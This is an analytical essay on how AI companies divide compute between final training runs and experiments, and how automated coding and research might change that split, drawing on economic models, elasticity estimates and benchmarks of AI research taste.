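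A company that wants the most effective compute in a single model at the end of the year should use every chip for experiments at first and then switch every chip to training, the developer noted. The best time to switch depends on how quickly methods improve. Shortening a twelve-month training run by one month reduces its training compute by about 8 per cent. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This is an improvement of about 8 per cent a month, so at this pace the company would do about as well to start training on the first day. METR assumes a faster pace, with software efficiency growing fivefold a year. At that pace, the company should experiment for between two and three and a half months, depending on β, and train for the rest of the year.

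Real companies have no such deadline, and the developer thought imposing a series of them would be unnatural. An alternative was to spread the cost of training over the year by multiplying three numbers: the company's stock of chips, the fraction of them in its largest training system, and the fraction of the year that system spends training models for use. A company with half of its chips in that system, which trains for four months of the year, would have a training share of 17 per cent. But optimising these quantities together with experiment compute looked like "a bit of a mess", because a run uses the methods that exist when it starts, and those methods depend on earlier decisions. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 revision does simulate the leading model's training run.

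The developer also suggested checking the existing percentages by calculating how many extra experiment chips would make up for losing one chip that runs automated coders. If the split were optimal, the answer would always be one, but the developer was willing to bet that it wasn't.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, does optimise. An imaginary planner chooses how to invest and how to divide compute to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. The planner values every future year and has no final deadline, so it never switches suddenly from one use of compute to another.

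However, the planner divides compute between training and inference, not between training and experiments. More training lets AI do more kinds of tasks, while more inference lets more copies of it work at once. Inference can also replace some training, since a model can reason for longer or try a problem many times. GATE assumes that replacing a tenfold increase in training takes 10 to 100 times as much inference, and that this works only up to a limit.

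GATE represents software research as a sum of money, without separating researchers from chips. This keeps the model simpler, but automated coders in it cannot make experiment chips scarcer or more plentiful relative to labour. Epoch AI advises using GATE for broad patterns and warns that its numerical predictions are much less reliable. Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs automated researchers, and Tadepalli leaves the division of chips among all their uses to future work.

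### Why companies train less than the rule suggests

Epoch AI estimates that final training runs account for 10 to 23 per cent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, but the rule gives a training share of 48 or 75 per cent at the starting level of coding labour. A share of 20 per cent would be best only if η were 4, and a share of 10 per cent only if η were 9. With equal weights, even an η of 4 requires a β of about 0.08. Doubling research effort would then eventually multiply software efficiency by about 5,000, which is hard to believe.

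It seems more likely that the rule leaves out some of the reasons companies run experiments than that companies are dividing their compute badly. With β at 0.3, a company with a 15 per cent training share would have only about half the effective compute it could have at 48 per cent. Several competing companies would probably not all overlook a gain of that size for years.

Part of the gap arises because the rule compares training only with experiments, while the observed shares are of total R&D compute, which also includes other uses such as synthetic data. If a third of the compute outside final runs went to these other uses, a training share of 15 per cent of R&D compute would be 21 per cent of training and experiments together, which narrows the gap but does not close it.

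A better explanation may be that experiments also make it cheaper to serve customers. In GATE, better software raises the value of every chip in use, whether the chip trains models or runs them. METR likewise assumes that training and inference become more efficient at the same rate. The rule as stated leaves out the savings on inference that come from experiments.

It is easy to add them. Let T be training compute, I the inference compute that serves customers, and *v* the importance of inference relative to training. The company then wants to maximise

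T × I^v × S^(1 + v)

The best amount of experiment compute is η(T + I), whatever the value of *v*, so a company should allocate compute to experiments in proportion to all the compute that the experiments improve.

OpenAI spent roughly $0.5 billion on final runs in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. With β at 0.3, the extended rule gives about $2.5 billion for experiments, so training would be 17 per cent of combined spending on training and experiments. This is close to what OpenAI seems to have done, and it leaves about $2 billion of Epoch AI's R&D total for everything else. The match is partly luck, since with β at 1 experiments would get only $0.75 billion and training's share would be 40 per cent. The extended rule may also overstate the savings, because some methods improve training more than inference. For instance, the reasoning methods of late 2024 let OpenAI train a smaller model,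 but reasoning models generate far more text for each answer.

Experiments also improve many later models, whereas a training run improves one model that the company will soon replace. The long-run η already includes the benefit to later models, but the rule gives equal weight to a 1 per cent gain in any of them. A company whose business is growing several-fold a year has reason to care more about the models it will sell in three years than about the one it sells now, so it should run more experiments than the rule implies. At the opposite extreme, a company that cares about only one model, as with the one-year deadline, trains for most of the year.

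Finally, the rule describes effective compute at one date, after the company has kept the same split for a long time. OpenAI's compute grew rapidly in 2025, and its main training method had changed the year before. A new method brings a burst of discoveries that take little compute, so it makes sense to experiment heavily while they last and train at full scale afterwards. A low training share could therefore be right in such a year even if it would be too low in the long run.

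Better data would help tell these explanations apart. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how much of their R&D spending goes to people, data, experiment compute and inference for research. If companies also published what they spend on final training runs and on serving customers, outsiders could work backwards from the extended rule to the η that each company's spending implies. If η rose as AI agents took over the coding, that would be some evidence that coding labour and experiment compute are complements.

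## Why automated coding could increase the demand for experiments

If coding labour and experiment chips are complements, automated coding could lead AI companies to move chips from training to experiments. AI would make coding less expensive, but every experiment would still need chips to run, and extra coding could not make up for a shortage of them. Chips would become the scarce input to research, and experiments would have to wait for them. An additional chip would then be more useful in experiments than in training.

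Suppose a researcher spends five days writing the code for an experiment, runs it for one day on 100 chips, and waits for the result before starting the next one. The chips are busy one day in six, so the researcher uses about 17 chips on average. If an AI agent writes the code ten times faster, in half a day, each cycle takes a day and a half, and the researcher's average demand quadruples to about 67 chips.

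The effect is much smaller for long tests. If each test runs for 30 days, faster coding raises average use only from 86 to 98 chips. But a researcher who prepares the next test while the current one runs could use ten times as many chips, however long the tests take. A company with only 17 experiment chips per researcher would then have a long queue of tests.

### What *AI 2027* projected

In April 2025, Dean projected how the leading AI company would divide its compute through the end of 2027. The table gives percentages of all the company's compute, including the compute used to serve customers. Some columns do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

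| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 27 | 22 | 20 |
| Synthetic data | 20 | 20 | 20 | 27 | 23 | 22 | 22 |
| Experiments | 4 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 21 | 28 | 35 |
| Agent compute | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Customers | 33 | 30 | 28 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 13 |
| Monitoring | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Average compute (H100 equivalents) | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 9 million | 12 million | 15 million |

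Dean attributes the rise in experiments to the company putting more effort into finding better algorithms in 2027, and to chips for experiments becoming a tighter bottleneck as AI takes over the research labour. Dean holds agent compute at 6 per cent because more agents would add to labour the company already has in abundance, while using chips that could have run experiments.

The company's stock of chips grows so quickly that training still gets 30 times as much compute in late 2027 as in 2024, while experiments get more than 500 times as much as they did in 2024.

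Automated coding explains only part of this increase. In the scenario, AI becomes a superhuman coder at the start of 2027, and experiments reach 21 per cent of compute in the second quarter. The rest of the increase comes once AI becomes a superhuman researcher in the third quarter and can do the whole research job.

Much of the fall in training's share of compute also comes from Dean's assumption that the company pretrains a large model in 2026 and spends 2027 post-training it, without another large pretraining run. Pretraining therefore drops from 24 per cent of all compute in 2024 to 1 per cent in late 2027, while post-training rises slightly, from 16 to 19 per cent. A company might pause pretraining even if it had plenty of chips for experiments. The share of compute used to serve customers falls by as many percentage points as training's share, because Dean expects the company to delay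 releasing its best models.

Dean called these figures a best guess, and if they prove right, it may be later than forecast. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI progress had been about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, the figures for late 2027 would apply to autumn 2028.

### How far AI has taken over the coding

The AI Futures Project also collected estimates in August 2026 of how much AI speeds up coding, and they vary a lot. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considers too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 reported an average speed-up of 4 times.

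One of the project's forecasters settled on a median speed-up of 2 times and guessed that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months. The forecaster equates an automated coder with a speed-up of about 20 times. On these numbers, an automated coder would arrive after about 21 months, in spring 2028.

Staff surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited research showing that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. The April survey may have had similar problems.

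Coding labour has become much cheaper, but it is not yet abundant. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI tried to measure how often agents finish the work that researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents working without human help completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

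Some evidence suggests that researchers respond by running more experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. By then, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in the research organisation. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, so they were mostly automating coding and routine research work. However, OpenAI's compute had also grown considerably since 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. OpenAI expects that compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

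In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the compute used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent within a week. Work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed compute. Researchers evidently had other runs they wanted to do, though perhaps less valuable ones. The figures combine training with experiments, so they do not show which of the two was short of chips.

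METR spent eleven weeks studying how AI affects research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

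In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much more productive researchers must have become for overall progress to double. Training compute accounts for part of the progress, so if software efficiency caused the whole acceleration, it must have improved more than twice as fast as before. Cotra considers two to three times as fast a reasonable range. But researchers need experiments as well as labour to improve software. If the two matter equally and the number of chips doesn't grow any faster, tripling the pace requires nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easiest ideas sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, which is close to the twelve times that some of them report informally.

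In Cotra's calculation, ten times the labour makes software improve only two to three times as fast, in large part because experiment compute is limited. However, Cotra assumed that labour and compute matter equally, so the result illustrates the bottleneck but doesn't test whether it exists. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against a hard limit in the near future, at least while Anthropic keeps adding chips at its recent pace.

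### Whether labour can replace chips

The best-known attempt to measure this is *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They then looked at how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to researchers.

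They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more compute per researcher. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below. The AI Futures Model's median assumption corresponds to a σ of about 0.87.

Whitfill and Wu first use the raw amount of research compute and estimate a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. Their second version counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. If next year's training run is ten times as large, the company needs ten times as much compute to run the same number. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean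 that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

Both versions use the same history, in which companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to a researcher's wage, so the growing share suggests that companies were substituting compute for researchers. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, because training runs grew so fast. If companies were buying near-frontier experiments, they spent a larger share on something that was getting more expensive, as one would expect if they had no good alternative.

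Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different data and assumptions:

| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The paper describes these results as qualitatively similar. That is true of the estimates in the second column, but the estimate in the first column depends on how one calculates the price of compute. With the alternative method, it falls slightly below 1, close to the AI Futures Model's assumption.

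The second column has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. As they acknowledge, this makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. The regression then measures only how headcount moved with relative prices at a given level of training compute, which is weak evidence on whether labour can replace experiments. The assumption also fixes the split between research and training in every year, so the study can't show how that split responds to cheaper labour. The one-to-three ratio is also doubtful, because much of what OpenAI called training compute probably did not go to final runs.

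Readers raised further objections when the analysis appeared on a forum. The list of models behind the training figures is very incomplete. It implies that OpenAI's research compute cost about $30 million, when press reports put the figure for 2024 at $1 billion or more. Underestimates would not bias σ if the figures were too low by the same factor every year, but they may not be. The method also assumes that companies can hire as many researchers as they like at the going wage, but good researchers are scarce and a company can absorb only so many new ones at a time.

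Another objection is that the effects of hiring more people are a poor guide to the effects of AI. The data cover companies employing more researchers of roughly the same kind, whereas AI could also make each researcher faster or more capable. This might replace chips even if adding staff does not.

Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method trains a model of a given ability with half the compute, an experiment at that level of ability needs half as much too. Including this effect would bring the raw-compute estimate closer to 1, though still above it. The other estimate doesn't change if companies keep enlarging their training runs, because the frontier moves up as fast as the methods improve. But a company could keep its largest model the same size for a while and run many more experiments near that scale.

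History also provides a rough check on whether near-frontier experiments are essential. If they were, one might expect algorithmic progress to have slowed over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips. But the leading companies may have avoided this slowdown by taking a growing share of those chips. Whether a company spends $1 million or $100 million on a model, it can run 500 tests at a thousandth of the model's size for half the model's cost.

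Whitfill accepted in the discussion that σ might change over time. If it fell, AI research could speed up rapidly at first and then stall for lack of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that labour can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than estimates from other fields suggest. The direction of the effect is therefore unsettled. Labour and compute could be strong complements, but the evidence gives little reason to prefer that assumption to the mild complementarity in the AI Futures Model.

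### How much the split could change

Ho and Whitfill (2025) later estimated, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, that 1 per cent more experiment compute raises research output by about 0.67 per cent. They base this on spending, because in a competitive market an input's share of the budget should match its effect on output. They guess that compute takes 59 to 75 per cent of OpenAI's research spending.

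This number limits how far automated coding can raise the value of chips in experiments. It cannot go above 1, where labour would no longer hold research back, so if it starts at 0.67, it can rise by at most a half. A company that divided its chips equally between training and experiments would then move to at most 60 per cent experiments and 40 per cent training, even if labour were unlimited and strongly complementary to chips.

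Dean projects a far larger increase than this, with experiment compute growing from a tenth of training compute in 2024 to 1.75 times training compute in late 2027. Complementarity alone could cause such a change only if 1 per cent more experiment compute raised research output by less than 0.06 per cent in 2024. Companies spent more on research chips than on researchers, which they would be unlikely to do if they believed the effect was that small. More likely, Dean's starting figure for experiments was too low and the pause in pretraining explains much of the remaining change.

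The argument also depends on labour being a constraint today. As a simplification, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. If that were true, automated coding would change neither the pace of research nor the best way to divide compute.

A company short of experiment chips can also buy more of them. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to expand its R&D compute in proportion. Counting this expansion separately lowers the share of the acceleration attributed to AI itself from METR's 80 per cent to less than half. Tadepalli illustrates the point with a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

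This is the Cobb–Douglas case again, in which more labour makes chips more valuable for both experiments and training and leaves the best split between them unchanged. Automated coding could therefore lead a company to want many times more chips for experiments without reducing the share it gives to training. Evidence that AI companies want more compute for experiments, such as OpenAI's record number of experiments, fits this case as well as it fits Dean's.

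Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this more directly by giving groups of researchers compute budgets of randomly chosen sizes and seeing how much they discover. A company could learn more by also varying how much help each group gets from agents. If extra compute increased discoveries by a larger percentage in the groups with the most help, that would be good evidence that compute and agents are complements.

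### Using cheap labour to save chips

Engineers can also use their extra labour to get more out of the chips they have. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews about this possibility with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers imagined each employee replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would multiply the company's labour by 900. In this scenario, compute for training and experiments keeps growing at its usual rate, and the copies run on additional chips.

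Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said tests were already backlogged waiting for compute. The researchers disagreed a good deal about how much improvements in engineering would help. The last two columns of the table show the effect on only the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | Overall AI progress | Experiments without bugs | Smaller experiments wherever possible |
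|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times as fast | 30% faster | 5% faster |
| 2 | About 3 times | 1.5 to 2 times | More than from removing bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 5 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | Very large |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 5% faster | 15 to 20% faster |

For comparison, with 900 times the labour, the formula Tadepalli uses would make software progress about 42 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill's estimate puts the exponent on labour at about a third, which would make progress roughly 10 times as fast. The comparison is loose because the researchers were estimating AI progress as a whole, not only software, but all five expected less than the formula Tadepalli uses would give. They were also a very small sample from the interviewers' own networks, and they answered before AI agents could do much research work.

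Some of the savings they described need only good engineering. An agent can watch a run day and night and stop it when it goes wrong, or find a subtle bug before the run wastes a week of chip time. OpenAI's agents already monitor training runs fairly well. EconoTimes reports that they succeeded at 79 per cent of these tasks, but at only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving. Better inference code would be especially useful for reinforcement learning experiments, which spend much of their time generating text. OpenAI staff also say that agents are very good at fixing problems with research infrastructure, and several teams that used to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments have seen fewer people come for help.

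These improvements could save a lot of compute, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs do. If agents raised the utilisation of experiments from 15 to 30 per cent, the same chips could run twice as many experiments. Engineers can also turn to work that needs few chips. One interviewee said that fine-tuning takes a small fraction of compute and that a shortage of talent limits it more than a shortage of chips does.

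Smaller experiments are less certain to save compute. The interviewees said that coding time is usually what limits small tests, so automated coding would let researchers run many more of them. But some techniques work only at scale. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, works on GPT-3 but may do nothing for GPT-2, so researchers who tested it only on GPT-2 might have discarded one of the most useful methods of the past decade. Whitfill and Wu's model has a fixed factor for how well people can extrapolate from small tests to large models. If AI helped people extrapolate better, a company could learn as much from fewer chips.

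Even large savings of this kind might not shift much compute back to training, because experiments that need less chip time are also more worth running. With mild complements and β at 0.3, a hundredfold rise in coding labour's contribution cuts the best training share from 48 to 41 per cent. If every experiment then needed only a tenth of the chip time, that share would recover only to about 43 per cent. The company would use nearly all of the saved chip time to run more experiments.

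## Why automated research could reduce the experiments needed per discovery

Automated AI research could save compute in ways that faster coding cannot, because AI would also choose the experiments and interpret the results. Suppose only two of a team's twenty ideas for a better training method work. Testing all twenty takes ten times as much compute as testing the right two. An AI that could rule out most of the bad ideas in advance, or in the first hour of each test, would find the same two improvements with far less compute. The company could then use the rest for training or to test more ideas.

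This kind of searching can take most of a project's compute. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) breaks down the compute behind the speech model Moshi, using logs of its training runs. Designing the architecture and tuning hyperparameters (settings such as how fast the model learns) took 71 per cent. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14 per cent, and training the final models took less than 4 per cent. Halving the design and tuning work through better judgement would have saved about nine times as much compute as the final models used.

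### Measuring research taste

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) try to measure how well AI models choose experiments, separately from how well they write code. Each of the eight open-ended tasks poses a problem in AI development, such as selecting pretraining data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, which is the same for every model, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports the results. The model then designs the next experiment, and this continues until it has used 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours have passed.

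Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, many of whom had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts had the same coding agent and budgets, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

A model that reaches the expert's score with half the chip time gets a compute multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of chip time to match what the best expert achieved in 40. Each attempt cost about $280, including chip time, compared with about $9,100 for an expert.

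The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5 months), compared with every 14 months before then. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two rates can differ because progress usually flattens out late in a project, so a slightly better researcher can pass the expert's final score much earlier. AI models are therefore improving faster at matching an expert's result with less compute than at surpassing it.

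### What a multiplier of 2.3 leaves out

An AI company could not give up more than half of its experiment chips just by handing its research to Opus 5.5. TasteVal's tasks fit on one H100 and typically take less than ten minutes to score, while researchers at the frontier often have no quick and reliable way to score their results. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. This drop could be chance, since there were so few tasks, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to the model because the experts never had to work without the score.

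The multiplier also describes experiments that run one after another. Doubling it halves the time a project takes on the same chip, but doesn't mean half as many chips could finish it in the original time. Jaffe and Sherburn think the multiplier for experiments run in parallel is probably growing even faster, but they did not measure it.

TasteVal gives each model its problem, so it does not test the choice of what to work on. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "tactical taste", which is designing experiments and interpreting results, from strategic taste, which is choosing the problem. There is less evidence on strategic taste, and the results are less impressive. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time. Guessing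 would give 50 per cent, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77 per cent of the time. This measures agreement with experts' opinions, but not whether the chosen research would have succeeded.

Better tactical taste could reduce the demand for chips because each discovery would take less compute, while better strategic taste could increase it by helping researchers find more problems worth using chips on.

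In July 2026 METR proposed a measure of how long AI agents can keep finding improvements, which it calls the expenditure horizon. This is the budget below which an agent would make more progress than human experts and above which it would make less. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors need roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent improvement. The agents' horizons were between $0 and $3,000, so even the best agent fell behind humans after a gain of little more than 1 per cent.

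METR tested models older than Opus 5.5 on a problem that people had worked on for years, whereas TasteVal's problems were new. But both results fit METR's suggestion that agents can find only certain types of improvement and soon use them up. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI-designed solutions by originality. None of these, nor any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts did not invent any new components either, so the lack of originality may be due as much to the 40-hour limit on projects as to the limits of AI.

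Agents can also waste chip time even when they have good judgement about what to test. In *ComputeWise*, Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions and simulated GPUs that replay recorded training runs. In one task, Opus 5.5 had to choose one of nine optimizers (algorithms that adjust a model's weights). Half an hour of training was enough to show that eight of them could not meet the required standard, but Opus 5.5 trained all nine to the end. It took 19 hours to reach the right answer, when a careful schedule would have taken four.

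Across eight models, the agents spent 52 per cent of their GPU time on work needed for the answer and 22 per cent on unnecessary work, and left the GPUs idle for the remaining 26 per cent. TasteVal would not count the idle time because it measures only the hours when a chip is busy. These percentages probably overstate the waste in ordinary research, since Pakhomov and colleagues selected tasks on which agents waste time. The problem also looks fixable, because the researchers removed more than 80 per cent of the extra time with a program that makes the agent plan its runs first and then stops any run that is no longer needed.

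### Whether the saved chips would go to training

If each discovery takes less compute, some ideas that were too expensive to test become worth testing, and the extra experiments could cancel some of the saving. Economists call this a rebound effect. It also happens when cars use less fuel and people drive more.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and divides them equally between training and experiments. It runs 500 experiments a year, each of which uses 100 chips on average. Its AI researchers then become good enough to learn as much from 50 chips as they used to learn from 100. What happens to training depends on how many experiments are now worth running:

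| Worthwhile experiments | Chips for experiments | Chips for training |
|---|---|---|
| 500, as before | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| 750 | 37,500 | 62,500 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 1,500 | 75,000 | 25,000 |

If the list of worthwhile experiments is fixed, the company can move half of its experiment compute to training, raising training's share from 50 to 75 per cent. If the list is open-ended, the company runs twice as many experiments and frees no compute. It could even move chips from training to experiments if the savings made enough new experiments worthwhile.

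The potential savings in chips grow as AI gets better at research. If TasteVal's trend continued for another year, the multiplier would reach about 37. A company with a fixed list could then do the work of its 50,000 experiment chips with about 1,400.

The simple rule for dividing chips, in which better taste leaves the best split unchanged, corresponds to the open-ended list. It holds only while taste improves more slowly than research gets harder. When Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's rate of improvement into the AI Futures Model, the share of simulations in which taste improved fast enough to keep accelerating progress by itself rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. If taste did improve that fast, it is unclear which way the best split would move.

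TasteVal provides some evidence for a rebound. Only 21 per cent of attempts by GPT-5, a model from 2025, improved their result after the first 30 hours of chip time, compared with 43 per cent for the newer Claude Fable 5.1. The better model gained more from the last quarter of the budget, so there was more reason to let it use that time. However, Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with a lot of room for improvement, and real projects may run out of room sooner.

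Many people in the field also think that researchers have more ideas than they can test. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the bottleneck as compute for experiments rather than ideas. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August 2026, which fits this view, although the company had also added many chips. Agents may also use all the chips they have, whether or not the work is needed. When Pakhomov and colleagues told agents to keep every GPU busy, the share of GPU time spent on unneeded work rose from 21 to 26 per cent.

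### Whether worthwhile experiments could run out

One reason to expect the list to run out is that ideas get harder to find. But that alone wouldn't lead companies to move chips into training, because the simple rule already accounts for research getting steadily harder, and the best split is still constant. Chips would move to training only if the difficulty of research started rising faster than it does now.

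The NanoGPT speedrun shows no sign of this so far. METR estimates that the human effort per successful contribution and the average speed-up from each have both stayed roughly constant since January 2025. METR had expected the effort to rise. AI tools may have offset some of the expected increase by helping contributors work faster. METR's estimates are based on two interviews and a language model's judgement.

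Software improvements must have limits, however, since no method could train a human-level researcher on a pocket calculator. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates that when AI first fully automates AI research, training could still become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient (6 to 16 orders of magnitude). The first two to six orders of magnitude would bring AI to the efficiency of human learning, a level that is possible because the human brain reaches it. The rest would come from surpassing the brain, and Forethought says this part involves a fair amount of guesswork.

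In Forethought's model, returns to research fall steadily as software approaches its limits. We can apply the simple rule for dividing chips to the model's median assumptions if we ignore the feedback from better AI to more research. When research first becomes fully automated, 1 per cent more experiment compute eventually raises software efficiency by 1.2 per cent, and the best share of compute for training is 45 per cent. Halfway to the limits, the gain falls to 0.6 per cent and the best training share rises to 63 per cent. Three-quarters of the way, the best training share is 77 per cent.

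This is the clearest route to a lasting shift toward training, but it may be a long way off. The median estimate puts software 11 orders of magnitude from its efficiency limit, so it would have to become about 300,000 times more efficient to get halfway. Automated research might cover that distance quickly. Forethought gives a 60 per cent chance that it would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20 per cent chance that it would fit more than ten. The latter would take software most of the way to the median limit.

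### Predicting results instead of running experiments

A researcher who can reliably predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested models' ability to make such predictions on 1,173 experiments from four of their tasks. They gave the models a description of each experiment and the results of earlier experiments in the same project, then asked them to predict the experiment's score.

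Guessing that the score would be the same as last time gave an average error of 0.61 on the scale used. Random variation between repeats of the same experiment makes an error of about 0.21 unavoidable. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. If the trend continues, models will close 90 per cent of it by October 2030, much later than the three-month doubling of the compute multiplier might suggest.

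Even perfect prediction of routine results might not free any chips for training. Jaffe and Sherburn expect a good predictor to save its compute for experiments whose outcomes are uncertain, which is another form of rebound. The company would run out of experiments worth running only if few uncertain ones were left that could change what it does.

Making predictions also takes compute. In one test, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments. It wrote down numerical predictions, set conditions for stopping a run early and searched the literature more widely. It became about 1.4 times as efficient with experiment compute, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no improvement, and the total cost rose by 53 per cent. On their figures, the extra thinking cost roughly $140 and saved at most $28 of chip time. The same thinking would easily pay for itself if the experiment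 took thousands of chips.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Small tests save compute only if their results also hold for large models. Sometimes they do. Muon, an optimizer first developed for the NanoGPT speedrun, is now widely used on much larger models. But METR notes that a company may not know how well a new pretraining method works at the frontier until it has spent millions of dollars on training. Other methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, may not work on small models at all.

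Forethought tried to account for methods that help only at larger scales by comparing two estimates of how quickly image-recognition algorithms had improved. Epoch AI estimated that efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI estimated 16 months, but it held performance fixed, which leaves those methods out. Forethought therefore cut its estimate of the returns to software research by almost half for a world in which companies stop adding chips. The two estimates may differ for other reasons, but Cunningham and colleagues also observe that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute.

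If an idea shows its value only when tested with at least a tenth of the final run's compute, testing ten such ideas takes at least as much compute as the final run. Better research taste could cut the number of ideas tested from ten to four, but it could not make each test much smaller. Experiments this large differ from training runs mostly in whether the company uses the model afterwards.

Better judgement could raise the training share of compute even if the number and size of runs stayed the same. Suppose a company attempts five large runs a year on 10,000 chips each, and only one produces a model good enough to use. That run counts as training, and the other four count as experiments. If automated researchers made better decisions and two runs succeeded, the compute for training usable models would double from 10,000 chips to 20,000.

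Deciding which large experiments to run may be one of the last parts of research that AI learns to do well. In a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Ryan Greenblatt*, the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research called "making calls on large experiments" the least verifiable part of AI research, because a company gets only a few tries and an AI has little feedback to learn from. Greenblatt also thinks experiments near the frontier scale have driven much of the progress so far. He still expects the skills AI learns on small experiments to carry over well enough to automate AI research fully around 2030 or 2031.

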